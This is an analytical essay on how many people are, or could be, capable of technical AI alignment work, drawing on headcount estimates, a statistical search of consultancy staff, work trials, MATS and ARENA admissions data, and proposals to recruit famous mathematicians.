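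The reasoning is that the first people in a field take the best opportunities and leave worse ones for later arrivals. Suppose every doubling of a field adds the same amount of progress. Total progress is then k × ln(n), where n is the number of people and k measures how much extra effort helps with the problem. One more person adds about k/n, so the argument depends on k as well as on the size of the field. For the same k, one more person adds k/600 in a field of 600 and k/3,000, or a fifth as much, in a field of 3,000.

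The size of the field matters, since using a figure in the low thousands instead of McAleese's count changes the answer by a factor of about five. But a headcount gives only n. If k is tiny because nobody knows what a newcomer should do, an additional person achieves little even in a field of ten.

Comparisons with other fields also tend to count different kinds of work. A commenter on McAleese's post pointed out that Britain had about 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023. Many of those people install, build or maintain things that already work. AI safety has few jobs like that, because researchers are still working out what works. A fairer comparison would be with the number of people researching new climate technologies.

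McAleese replied that it is hard to know what to compare AI safety with, and offered two extremes: the Apollo Program, which took about 400,000 full-time equivalents, and the law of universal gravitation, which took one person, Isaac Newton.

Apollo could use 400,000 people because engineers already understood the physics and could divide the job into parts. One team could design a valve while another sewed a spacesuit, and each could test its work against a specification. Putting 400,000 people on Newton's problem would not have produced the law of gravitation 400,000 times faster, because nobody could have told them what to do. The count of one person for Newton's work also depends on a narrow definition. A broader count would include Kepler, whose laws of planetary motion Newton relied on, as well as Tycho Brahe and his assistants, who made the decades of observations from which Kepler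 worked out those laws.

Alignment has some work of each kind. Writing the code for an unlearning experiment is closer to making a valve, and finding a way to draw out what a model knows is closer to Newton's problem. If Shah and Karnofsky are right that there are now many well-defined tasks, a small headcount is good reason to think the field needs more people. It is not a good reason if Wentworth is right that most of those tasks miss the core problems, at least for the kind of people the field has been recruiting.

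McAleese used ChatGPT to estimate the sizes of a list of past projects, and thought, judging from that list, that a few thousand talented and focused people could make progress on a major technical problem. Even if the estimates are right, the projects' success shows only that a few thousand people were enough for those problems. One reader answered that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. That argument is persuasive if the surplus people merely achieve nothing, but weaker if they take up scarce mentors' time or if their work makes models more capable without making them safer.

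Emphasising how few people work on the problem can also alienate researchers. One commenter on the 80,000 Hours estimate objected that it ignored many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of the people it included. The commenter added that more AI researchers were becoming concerned about the risks on their own, and that telling them they did not count might drive them away. A professor who has studied the problem for years may well conclude that the field does not want her if she hears that only 400 people in the world are working on it.

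### Payrolls and the capable pool

A headcount of the field changes when employers and donors change their plans, even if nobody's ability changes. McAleese's list marks three technical groups as closing in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the technical side of MIRI, and a group at New York University. Together they had 25 FTE, which drop out of the 2025 total unless the researchers found jobs elsewhere on the list, though the researchers could still do the same work. The UK government raised the count when it created its AI Security Institute in 2023. The 50 technical FTE there include people who could already do the work but had no such job to apply for.

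The growth curve has the same limitation. If technical FTE kept growing by 21% a year, the total would rise from 604 in 2025 to about 1,570 by 2030. That would require about 970 more full-time posts and people employers would hire to fill them. The curve doesn't show whether the world has 2,000 such people or two million.

A shortage of able people can also keep a headcount low. Aschenbrenner reported in 2023 that OpenAI would have loved to hire more alignment researchers but that few great ones were focusing on the problem. That suggests money was not the only limit there, although he was counting only researchers who met a high bar and already worked on the problem, not those who could have switched to it.

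In the simplest case, the number of people at work is the number of funded posts or the number of willing people who meet the employers' bar, whichever is smaller. The headcount is therefore 100 both in a field with 100 posts and 5,000 such people, which needs money, and in a field with 5,000 posts and 100 such people, which needs recruits.

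## A statistical search through three million employees

Some potential recruits already have the skills and use them elsewhere. Schons and colleagues searched companies that offer machine learning consulting and estimated how many of their employees could do technical research. Their median estimate was 1,121 out of about 3,269,000, or roughly one in 2,900. If the model's assumptions are right, there is an 80% chance that the true number is between 252 and 3,165.

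MxS's *Nepenthe*, the lead author's page about the project, explains where the idea came from. An earlier project had collected 208 proposals from 48 experts for reducing AI risk, and many promising ones seemed stuck for lack of competent engineers and researchers. Big consultancies employ millions of people and already sell their time by the day, so perhaps a funder could buy some of it.

### The firms and the definition

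Schons and colleagues found firms through their own contacts, web searches, a business database, the affiliations on research papers and the sponsor lists of machine-learning conferences. They searched only in English. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept the 403 that credibly offered machine-learning consulting.

These 403 companies range from Tata Consultancy Services, with 640,000 employees, to firms with fewer than five people on LinkedIn. They include some that few people would call consultancies. Cohere and Mistral AI develop their own language models, Cerebras makes AI chips, Scale AI supplies training data, and Yandex is best known for its search engine. The estimates for these five add up to 213 people, almost a fifth of the total. MxS calls the people in the study "largely invisible to the AI safety ecosystem", but an engineer at Mistral is easy to find and presumably already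 has plenty of work.

The people the study was looking for had to be able to:

- train a model such as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from scratch
- turn a written description of a method into working code
- work out why a model is misbehaving or its training has gone wrong
- read research papers and turn the ideas into a plan
- report progress and problems clearly.

There also had to be some evidence of these skills, such as public code or papers.

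### From a CV to a probability

The researchers began by labelling 585 CVs by hand, judging that 153 of the people met the definition and 432 did not. The CVs came from small AI safety groups, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from large consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte.

Nobody could read three million CVs this way, so the researchers looked for quicker methods that gave similar answers. They built three keyword filters, which all required a term such as "machine learning" or "deep learning". The first also looked for signs of research, such as "interpretability" or "research scientist". The second threw out CVs with words that suggested a non-expert, including "certificate" and "Udemy", a site that sells online courses. The third did both. It picked out only 46 of the 153 experts but wrongly included just 8 of the 432 others.

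They also gave CVs to three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and asked whether each person could design and build a complex model from scratch. In tests on the labelled CVs, Claude Sonnet 4 found 90 of the 153 experts and wrongly accepted 11 other people, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found 109 and wrongly accepted 74.

Each of these six classifiers, the filters and the language models, gives a yes or a no. They probably share some mistakes, so six yeses are not the overwhelming evidence they would be if the mistakes were independent. For example, a data scientist might describe a standard tool so impressively that all three language models classify the person as having built it. The second and third yes would then add very little evidence.

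The statistical model allows for such shared mistakes. It supposes that each classifier gives every CV a hidden score and answers yes when the score passes a threshold. The hidden scores can be correlated, and the researchers used the labelled CVs to estimate how strongly. The model can then calculate how likely any pattern of six answers is for an expert and for a non-expert.

To turn that into the probability that a given person is an expert, the model uses Bayes' theorem:

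odds after seeing the answers = odds beforehand × (chance of these answers from an expert ÷ chance of these answers from a non-expert)

The odds beforehand come from the base rate, the share of staff who are experts. Nobody knew the base rate in these firms, so the researchers assumed an average for each size of firm: 10% for firms with fewer than 100 staff, 5% for those with 100 to 1,000, 1% for those with 1,000 to 10,000, and 0.1% for anything larger. As MxS points out, a specialist firm of 50 people and a conglomerate of 100,000 have very different shares of technical experts.

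Finally, the researchers ran the whole calculation 1,000 times. Each run used a fresh random selection of the labelled CVs, drawn with replacement so that some appeared twice and others not at all. It also drew new base rates from a range around the assumed averages. The spread of the 1,000 results gave the 80% interval.

These methods work best with individual profiles, which the researchers didn't have for most employees. The language models read about 250,000 profiles, less than 8% of the total, and nobody read the rest. For many firms, including the largest, the researchers had only the number of people who matched each LinkedIn keyword search. They filled the gap with artificial employees, generated so that the right number matched each search and the searches overlapped realistically. Where they could compare this method with real profiles, its figures were too high, so they halved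 its results.

### What a flag is worth when experts are rare

On the labelled CVs, the combined model flagged 121 of the 153 experts, for a sensitivity (the share of experts flagged) of 0.79. It left 400 of the 432 non-experts unflagged, for a specificity (the share of non-experts left unflagged) of 0.926, and wrongly flagged the other 32. In this sample, 121 of the 153 people it flagged were experts, so a flagged person had a 79% chance of being one.

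Those odds depend on how common experts are, and in the labelled sample they were very common, at 26%. Suppose instead that exactly 1,121 of the 3,269,000 employees qualify and that the model makes errors at the same rates:

- correct flags: 1,121 × 0.79 ≈ 890
- wrong flags: (3,269,000 − 1,121) × 0.074 ≈ 242,000

Only about one flag in 270 would be correct, because the 7.4% error rate applies to more than three million people.

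The same calculation for each size of firm shows how much the assumed base rate matters. The table follows 10,000 employees in each group.

| Staff at the firm | Assumed base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flagged person qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 10% | 791 | 666 | 54% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 396 | 703 | 36% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1% | 79 | 733 | 10% |
| Over 10,000 | 0.1% | 8 | 739 | 1% |

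Two people with identical CVs, one at a small specialist firm and one at Accenture, would therefore get very different scores. That is reasonable if the assumed rates are right. But if the true rate at the largest firms were 0.2%, a flagged person there would have a 2% chance of qualifying, and the estimate for those firms would roughly double.

Six firms (Tata, Accenture, Deloitte, Cognizant, IBM and Capgemini) employ about three-quarters of the staff in the study. The separate estimates for these firms add up to about 315 people. Doubling the base rate for these six would raise the study's total from 1,121 to roughly 1,440, even with no new information about their employees.

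The results for individual firms show the same dependence. The study lists Supply Solutions, a Brazilian company, with 47,000 staff, and none of the six classifiers flagged anyone there. The estimate is still 3 experts, with an interval of 0 to 10, because the model allows for experts whom all six missed. At Tata the interval runs from 12 to 322, a factor of 27. The assumed rate for firms of that size has an 80% range of about 0.01% to 0.23%, a factor of 22. Most of the uncertainty about Tata therefore seems to come from the assumed rate rather than from what the researchers observed there.

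The figure of 242,000 wrong flags is too pessimistic, partly because it counts every flag equally, whereas the model gives a person with six yeses a much higher probability than someone with two. The error rates are also probably lower among ordinary employees, because a Coca-Cola sales manager is much easier to rule out than a data analyst at a consultancy. Gemini wrongly accepted at least 13% of the non-experts in the labelled sample, but it flagged only 30 of Coca-Cola's 60,000 staff. The total still depends on the assumed base rates, since the model multiplies by them whatever answers the classifiers give.

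The 80% interval covers only part of this problem, because it lets the base rates vary around their assumed averages but doesn't allow for the averages being badly wrong. Checking the averages directly would mean labelling a large random sample of CVs. If 0.1% is right for the largest firms, a sample of 10,000 CVs would contain about ten experts, and the researchers would have to label 17 times as many CVs as the original 585.

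### Trying the method on familiar companies

Schons and colleagues tested their method on companies where they had a good idea how many experts it should find. MxS reports that the method correctly found many at AI companies such as OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face, and few or none at Patagonia, Crocs and the British Museum.

The second half of that test was too easy. The researchers assumed a base rate of 0.01% for companies outside AI, so their starting estimate for Crocs, which has 5,500 staff, was about half a person. For a consultancy of the same size, it would have been 55. A result near zero for Crocs was therefore likely even if the classifiers were poor.

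At the AI companies, the method often gave numbers that can't be right.

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Estimated experts (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 6,500 | 237 (166 to 414) |
| OpenAI | 6,500 | 96 (61 to 173) |
| Hugging Face | 603 | 46 (27 to 80) |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 9 (1 to 26) |
| Mila | 872 | 0 (0 to 0) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 67 | 0 (0 to 0) |

By then, Anthropic had trained some of the world's most capable models, and the study used one of them as a classifier. McAleese had counted 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic in technical safety alone. One of the keyword filters matched 424 staff at Mila, a large academic institute for AI research in Quebec. An estimate of exactly zero therefore looks like a fault in the calculation.

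The researchers attribute this to missing data. They did not run the language models on some of these companies because of their size and the cost. Anthropic, Mila and Thinking Machines Lab all lack language-model scores, so their estimates come from the artificial employees. Anthropic's estimate therefore provides almost no information about the company. The assumed rate of 1% for a firm of 2,000 gives 20 experts, and halving that gives 10, close to the published 9.

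Missing data doesn't explain DeepMind, where all three language models did read the profiles. Claude flagged 1,285 people there. A standard correction gives an estimate from Claude's flags without any assumed base rate:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Claude flagged 19.8% of DeepMind's staff as experts. On the labelled CVs, it had flagged 58.8% of experts and 2.5% of non-experts. With those rates, the formula estimates that about 31% of DeepMind's staff, or 2,000 people, are experts, more than eight times the study's figure of 237. The assumed rate of 1% may suit an ordinary technology firm of that size, but it is far too low for a leading AI laboratory.

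The same correction fails at the consultancies. Claude flagged 25 of the 41,000 staff at Booz Allen Hamilton, or 0.06%. If it had wrongly flagged 2.5% of non-experts there, it would have flagged about a thousand people, so the formula gives a negative number of experts. The error rates measured on the labelled CVs don't fit large consultancies, so the researchers assumed base rates instead. This was reasonable, but it means that a large part of the answer came from their judgment.

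The estimates' failures at AI companies do not show that the consultancy total is too low, because those companies are unusual and the assumed rates were chosen with consultancies in mind. The estimates did better for the firms that took part in the study's work trial, where they agreed with what the firms said about their own staff and with the researchers' reading of the CVs. That is some reason to trust the figures for small specialist firms, though it is not evidence for the figures for Tata or Accenture.

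MxS also reports that 81 firms showed a confident sign of expertise and employed about 80% of the experts. The list of firms may be more useful than the total number of experts, because a funder could contact those firms without knowing whether the true total is 500 or 2,000.

### What the 1,121 people could do

The definition describes someone who can build a model to a specification and fix it when it breaks. In N(b, c), the bar b is technical competence, and the conditions c include someone else deciding what to build. One of these consultants could therefore do the work Shah had in mind for a well-mentored student, but perhaps not the mentor's.

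The figure also doesn't account for whether people would be willing to do the work. This may matter less than usual with a consultancy, because an employee can spend two months on an alignment project without changing jobs or moving to another city. But the firm must want the contract, and its best engineers may already be busy with clients who pay more.

In one respect, the criteria are stricter than alignment work requires. The researchers told the language models to reject people who mainly use existing models, even if they do advanced work such as fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further). Many alignment experiments consist of fine-tuning an existing model and measuring what changes. Someone who fine-tunes models every day for a bank could probably do this work for a safety team after a few weeks of reading, but would not be among the 1,121.

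The search misses people from other disciplines because the keyword filters exclude anyone whose CV does not mention machine learning or a related term. This probably rules out many of the physicists Wentworth favours. The strict filter even discarded CVs containing the words "carbon" or "physiology", presumably because those words were more common among the non-experts in the labelled sample. The study also leaves out universities, and it includes technology companies only if they were also on the list of consultancies.

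The 1,121 is therefore an estimate of how many people have one kind of skill in one kind of company. It is nearly twice McAleese's count of 604 technical FTE, but the two figures should not be added, because McAleese counted jobs rather than people with a particular skill.

### Larger pools

Other recent counts of people who work on AI are much larger, mainly because they ask less of each person.

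| Who is counted | People | How a person gets into the count |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI workforce, 2025 (Interface) | 1.6 million | A public profile that suggests AI work or knowledge |
| Authors submitting to AAAI's 2026 conference | over 75,000 | A name on a submitted paper |
| In-person attendance at ICML 2026 | 20,456 | A registration |
| Experts in 403 consultancies (Schons and colleagues) | 1,121 | Estimated ability to build and debug models |

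The largest figure comes from Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026). Interface, a European think tank, started with a commercial database of 616 million workers and used a language model to sort the AI workforce into three tiers. The lowest tier includes people in non-technical jobs who know something about AI. The middle tier covers software and data professionals, and the highest covers people who develop, apply or research deep learning, the family of methods behind modern AI.

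The highest tier is the closest to what Schons and colleagues were looking for, and it is a minority everywhere. In a 2025 analysis of 31 countries, Interface found the largest shares in South Korea (27%), Israel (23%) and Japan (20%). In Germany the share is about 15%, with over 17,000 people in the highest tier, more than 75,000 in the middle and nearly 25,000 in the lowest. If all 1.6 million people were divided in the same proportions as in Germany, about 230,000 would be in the highest tier worldwide.

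That would be one worker in about 2,700, almost the same as the one in 2,900 that Schons and colleagues estimated for their consultancies. This is odd, because companies that sell machine-learning services should employ a higher proportion of experts than the global workforce. The stricter definition must explain part of it, because many people who apply deep learning could not build a model from scratch. The low base rate assumed for the largest firms could explain another part, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

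Interface's tiers also have measurement problems. The language model put 80 of 100 test profiles in the right tier. Such errors can badly distort the count for a small tier next to a large one. For example, if one in ten of the Germans in the middle tier really belonged in the highest, the highest would grow by 7,500, or more than 40%.

Counting conference authors avoids having to judge CVs, because every author has at least put their name to some research. AAAI (2026), an association that runs one of the largest AI conferences, reports that its 2026 meeting received nearly 29,000 papers from more than 75,000 authors. That is three-quarters of Aschenbrenner's 2023 guess for the whole of machine learning, although the conference also covers other areas of AI. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that nearly all the recent growth in computer science papers comes from an increase in the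 number of authors, rather than from each author writing more.

An author list does not show what each person did, however. One author may have designed the whole study while another cleaned the data. Many submissions also fail. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, accepted 6,552 of 24,661 papers in 2026, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Attendance is an even weaker sign of ability, and it is limited by the size of the venue. In-person registration for the 2026 meeting in Seoul sold out, so the count of 20,456 attendees leaves out anyone who could not get a place.

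Deciding whom to count has long been difficult. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) describes a workshop where more than 150 experts struggled to agree on what AI is and who counts as an AI practitioner. Interface resolves this with tiers, and Schons and colleagues with a strict definition.

Both still rely on public professional profiles, which are much less common in China. Interface therefore leaves China's domestic workforce out of its figures, but cites other research suggesting that cities like Beijing and Shanghai have more than 500,000 technology workers. Schons and colleagues searched in English and found only a few Chinese firms. Yet about 20,000 of the papers submitted to AAAI's 2026 conference, roughly two-thirds of the total, came from China.

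## What work trials, training programmes and hiring rounds show

Two consultants can both write "fine-tuned language models for clients" on their CVs when one designed the training and the other only ran a colleague's script. A three-day work trial with unfamiliar code will usually show the difference. It can also reveal someone whose CV undersells them, which a keyword filter can't do.

Trials cost far more than reading CVs, though. When Schons and colleagues tried out consulting firms, most charged between $45 and $350 an hour. Even at $45, trialling each of the 3,269,000 employees in their CV search for three eight-hour days would cost about $3.5 billion, excluding grading. Trials therefore cover few people, and those people are rarely typical because they chose to apply and were then selected.

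### Eight firms and one task

Schons and colleagues approached 97 firms about a two-month alignment project. More than half of these firms were not among the 403 consultancies in the CV search. The researchers made contact with 47 firms, and 20 applied. Some applicants withdrew and the researchers rejected others, leaving eight for the trial in July and August 2025.

Each firm supplied the equivalent of two full-time people for three days. The firms had to extend an algorithm that makes a model unlearn chosen facts, then connect it to a demanding test that retrains the model on some of those facts and checks whether others come back. They reported progress daily and handed in their code with a written account.

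Two machine-learning researchers graded each submission. Technical correctness counted for 40%, experimental rigour for 25%, and code quality and communication for 15% each, with up to 10% extra for going beyond the task. Three firms scored above 90%, and the researchers recommended them for technical AI safety work. Two more scored between 50% and 70% and got a conditional recommendation. The other three scored below 50%.

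Five of the eight consultancies tested passed, but eight firms are too few to show what share of consultancies can do this work. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random, the result would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. In fact, the eight were firms that had answered, wanted the contract and got through an interview. The rate among all 97 firms could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the 89 untested firms could have passed, to 97%, if all of them could have.

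The result is also weak evidence about a firm's other staff, because a consultancy with 5,000 employees can pass by sending two excellent engineers. A firm that passes may still be unable to start work. The smaller firms tended to say they were short of capacity, and the larger ones wanted contracts of a minimum size.

The trial showed that some people outside the field can carry out a difficult alignment experiment to a very high standard. But the researchers had already chosen the method, the code and the test. Since the firms also wanted someone from outside the firm to set the direction, hiring them would take up the time of senior researchers, who are already scarce. A firm may need less of that time than the same number of newcomers working separately, because its own managers can check code and enforce deadlines. Two days a month from a senior researcher might be enough for a team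 of ten, though nobody has tested this.

Two AI agents of the time, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, failed the same task, scoring between 30% and 40% in eight runs each. Most runs produced a reasonable version of the method, but few completed any unlearning and none finished the final test. Those scores are now out of date. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has since reported that models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. Schons and colleagues concluded that good consultancies could deliver research work that AI could not, but this may no longer be true.

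### Who gets into the training programmes

Far more people go through training programmes than through trials like this one. The programmes also show how people perform over a longer period, usually one to three months.

ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the machine-learning skills that safety research needs. It looks for people who are likely to work on safety rather than on AI development in general, and who can program well, especially in Python. Applicants take a coding test and then an interview. MATS, the mentoring programme, has each fellow carry out a research project over 10 to 12 weeks. Its summer 2026 round was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The most detailed figures on its admissions come from MATS (2026), an analysis of five rounds of applications.

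| Programme | Applications | Offers | Offers per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, January 2026 | about 370 | 34 | 9 |
| ARENA, May 2026 | 571 | 30 or 35 | 5 or 6 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 | 5 |

ARENA's admission rate fell sharply between January and May, but its number of places hardly changed. The rate fell because 200 more people applied, and it would have fallen just as far even if all of them had been excellent.

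Most people who get into these programmes seem to stay in the field. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. LASR Labs, a full-time research programme in London, reports 90% for AI safety and security. These figures show that employers want the people the programmes choose, but not how much the training helped. For example, six of the 26 people who finished ARENA's May course had a full-time safety job lined up, but all six had secured it before the course began.

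A place on a training programme also works as a credential. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* summarises a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, who mostly credited the programme with giving them connections and a stronger CV rather than new skills. Alumni chose whether to answer, and the successful ones probably did so more often. But if the respondents are right, some of the gap between the careers of admitted and rejected applicants comes from the admission itself. An employer who sees MATS on one CV and not on another may interview only the first person, even if the two are equally able.

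### How well the screens work

In summer 2026 MATS used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell short and then to grade the others. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula for applicants interested in experimental work:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Scores ran from 0 to 4. The programme multiplied an applicant's research skills score by 0.6 if their experience was far from the mentors' work. A particle physicist with full marks for research skills could get 2.4 instead of 4, lowering their overall score by 0.8. Applicants who reached the mentors averaged about 2.5 overall, so the rule could easily exclude the kind of physicist Wentworth hopes to recruit.

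Roughly the top 600 applicants went on to the mentors, along with some who reached them by other routes. The mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted to work with, often after an interview or a work test. One mentor's test takes about 12 hours.

Mentors in the earlier rounds rated the fellows after working with them, and those ratings can be used to check this kind of selection. In three rounds, the information in people's applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings. A standard coding test predicted well who would get in, but its scores had almost no relation to the mentors' ratings.

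A separate check gave a similar result. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one group of MATS mentors, which sets its own five-hour engineering test. Among the 87 people who completed it in 2026, MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between the test score and the application score, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

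These figures probably understate how well the screens work, because everyone who took the engineering test had already done well on the application, and everyone with a mentor's rating had been admitted. A study of airline pilots might find that those with slightly better eyesight fly no better, because the medical examination has already excluded people with poor eyesight. MATS's score may likewise be good at identifying people who would struggle but nearly useless for choosing between the 100th applicant and the 200th.

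A few people reached the mentors despite failing the screen, so their results are a better test of it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind trains some candidates himself and chooses among them by his own process. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 23 of his trainees also went through the central screen, which passed nine and failed 14. Mentors ranked five of the nine and eight of the 14, about the same share of each group. Nanda had already picked these people, and some of the rankings may be his own, so the 14 don't represent everyone who failed. But their results show that an experienced mentor can want someone the central screen would have rejected.

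### What employers and mentors want

Disagreements like this are common because mentors need different things. MATS found that interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research experience, while control and oversight mentors cared more about software engineering and soft skills. Applicants to mentors who test models for dangerous capabilities did slightly worse if they had higher marks for soft skills. *Picking mentors for research programmes* describes some mentors who want an engineer to run their experiments, others who want an assistant to help develop their ideas, and others who want someone who will find a direction alone.

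An applicant who fails with one mentor can succeed with another. The group run by Anthropic and OpenAI turned down 80 people after its engineering test, but 29% of them still appeared on at least one mentor's ranking.

Employers differ in the same way. The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 mostly wanted senior people who need little supervision, and a three-month programme for newcomers can't produce such people. Some years earlier, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation, expected to hire two research engineers and one infrastructure specialist for every researcher, according to *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a collection of conversations with people trying to expand the field. An organisation with that plan would choose a good programmer over a good theorist.

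JJ Hepburn, who advised people trying to enter the field, gave another reason in the same collection. He thought reviewers worry more about hiring a bad candidate than about missing a good one, partly because they have to justify their hires. A bad hire takes up a manager's time for months and everyone can see the mistake, while the organisation never learns what a rejected applicant would have done. When Hepburn talked to people who had applied for a role he advertised, he also found that their applications had left out important facts. Someone might write only that they belonged to a group they had founded.

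He also described people who narrowly miss selection, such as someone who comes 53rd when there are 50 places. Without the credential, they look weaker in the next competition and may narrowly miss out again. After a few rounds, two people who began with nearly equal ability can have very different CVs.

### How mentors limit the number admitted

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and some mentors offer two or three. An early mentoring scheme run by Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, shows how mentors' time limits the number of places. He took 14 people from an introductory course and gave each of them half an hour a week. In the second stage he kept seven of them and gave each an hour. Both stages took seven hours of his week. He had no more time to give, so seven people would have had to leave even if all 14 had been brilliant.

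An invented programme shows what this does to an estimate of the capable pool. It gets 1,000 applications every year, always from equally able people. Each mentor can take three fellows, and mentors never accept anyone they think would fall below the bar. To keep things simple, suppose they are always right about this. The number admitted is then

admitted = the smaller of (3 × number of mentors) and (number of capable applicants)

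The table compares two possible worlds, one in which 60 of the applicants are capable and one in which 300 are.

| Mentors | Places | Admitted if 60 are capable | Admitted if 300 are capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| 80 | 240 | 60 | 240 |
| 160 | 480 | 60 | 300 |

With 20 mentors, the programme admits 60 people and rejects 94% of applicants in both worlds. Judging ability by admissions would suggest that 6% of applicants are capable, which is right in the first world but five times too low in the second. If the programme doubles its mentors to 40, the apparent number of capable people in the second world doubles to 120, although nobody has become better at research. Admissions reveal the true number only when mentors start to leave places empty.

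Real programmes seem to be well short of that point. MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list for its summer 2026 round, and it is adding a third yearly round. If each round has 120 places, this would raise the yearly number of fellows from 240 to 360, whether or not the applicant pool changed.

Doubling the number of mentors is harder in practice than in the table. MATS asks advisers to choose among people who offer to mentor, so a sudden expansion would probably mean accepting some the advisers now reject. Fellows would then get worse supervision, and some who would have cleared the bar with a good mentor might not. In the notation N(b, c), adding mentors gives more people the conditions c but may also make those conditions worse.

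So far there is little sign that standards have fallen at MATS. Mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds. But mentors may judge fellows against others they have recently worked with, in which case the average would stay much the same even if standards had fallen.

### Two readings of a rejection

A programme that turns down 95% of applicants may be getting few good ones, or it may be getting more than it has places for. In summer 2026, MATS had 2,203 applicants, of whom 189 were ranked by at least one group of mentors, and it made about 120 offers. If every ranked applicant was capable, MATS had at least 50% more capable applicants than places, so a shortage of good applicants can't explain all of its rejections.

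The figures give much less information about everyone else. No mentor ranked about 870 of the people who reached the mentor stage. Some were surely too weak, but the programme had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so a typical mentor had room for one or two people and little reason to rank a tenth choice. Roughly 1,140 more people never reached a mentor. The screen gave most of them low scores, but it also failed 14 of Nanda's trainees who did as well with mentors as the nine it passed.

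Results after admission give some support to the second reading. MATS turns down about 95% of applicants based on their applications and some short tests. After it has watched fellows work for three months, they can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding, and in recent rounds about 80% of those who applied got it. If most fellows turn out well, and the screens can't reliably distinguish the last person admitted from the next few hundred applicants, many of those applicants would probably have turned out well too. The argument is weaker further down the list, where the screens may be quite reliable.

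The admissions data therefore suggest that capable applicants outnumber places, perhaps several times over, which fits Shah's view in 2022 that many people could contribute if there were enough mentors. But the data can't show whether that round had 200 capable applicants or 1,000, and they leave out able people who never apply.

MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15% of the 567 returning applicants and 6% of the first-timers. Some returning applicants may have improved since they were rejected, and some may have been good enough the first time. Or only the stronger ones may have come back. MATS can't yet tell, because its form asks whether people have applied before but not when. The analysis recommends recording how they did last time, but that would still miss people who gave up. Hepburn knew applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund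 who had received no feedback and said they would not apply again.

A programme could instead track everyone near the cut-off, whether or not they reapply. Three years later, it might compare the 60 lowest-ranked people it admitted with the 60 highest-ranked people it rejected. If the two groups had done equally good work, the rejected group must have been capable. If the rejected group had done worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because its members would also have gone without a mentor, a salary and a well-known name on their CVs. They might have done just as well with the same support, which c assumes people receive.

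A lottery would solve that problem. The programme could admit its clear favourites, then draw the last 20 places at random from the next 80 people. Mentors would rate all the fellows without knowing who got in by lottery. If the lottery winners did about as well as the favourites, the programme could draw from further down the list next time, and keep going until the ratings fell. Yale EA, a student group, did something simpler with its introductory course. After two years without finding evidence that its interview scores predicted how engaged people would become, it admitted everyone it interviewed, so it could later check the scores against the whole group. Admitting everyone is cheap for a discussion course but expensive for a programme that pays each fellow a salary and rents them a room.

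Giving a work test to a random sample of the people MATS rejected would be cheaper. Suppose 200 of them took the five-hour engineering test. If 20 did as well as the people who received offers, that would suggest there are about 200 such people among the roughly 2,100 rejected. If only two did, the figure would be about 20, and the first reading would look much stronger, at least for engineering. The test would not identify people whose main strength is choosing what to work on.

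## Proposals to recruit the world's best minds

Training programmes and most employers choose among the people who apply, but some people worried about AI want to offer enormous sums directly to people already famous for their ability. Their usual example is Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Fields Medal in 2006 and works across an unusually wide range of mathematics. A commenter on the forum post *terry tao is hosting an ai to assist mathematical reasoning* complained about the "community obsession with Tao" and said they heard the suggestion to recruit him several times a year, with the only reason given being that he is famous for being very smart.

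Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had already said of Tao, "We'd absolutely pay him if he showed up". But whenever Yudkowsky asked about recruiting someone like Tao, advisers told him that money would not get people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that the approach had failed even with ordinary university professors.

In June 2022, P., a user of the forum LessWrong, knew of no attempt to persuade Tao or people like him and asked whether anyone had tried. P. posted a draft email to Tao and gave readers about two weeks to object. Readers said it sounded pushy and gave Tao no reason to trust a stranger's view of what was urgent. One warned that each clumsy approach would make him less likely to listen to a better one. P. then learned that someone with a much better chance would soon contact Tao, and turned to finding other people.

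### Colbourn's fellowship

The most detailed plan came from Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, which he wrote between November 2021 and November 2022. His basic offer, by invitation only, was $5 million for a year's work on alignment, regardless of the results. He would consider contracts as short as three months and sums as high as $1 billion.

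An earlier version aimed at people with a "1 in a million level of intelligence", and Colbourn suggested ways to find them. A funder could invite every Fields medallist, or the winners of Nobel Prizes and programming contests. It could also look for the highest-paid engineers, the highest scorers on standardised tests, or the best players of board and video games. He also proposed asking leading alignment researchers who would be on their dream team, leaving out anyone likely to join the field anyway.

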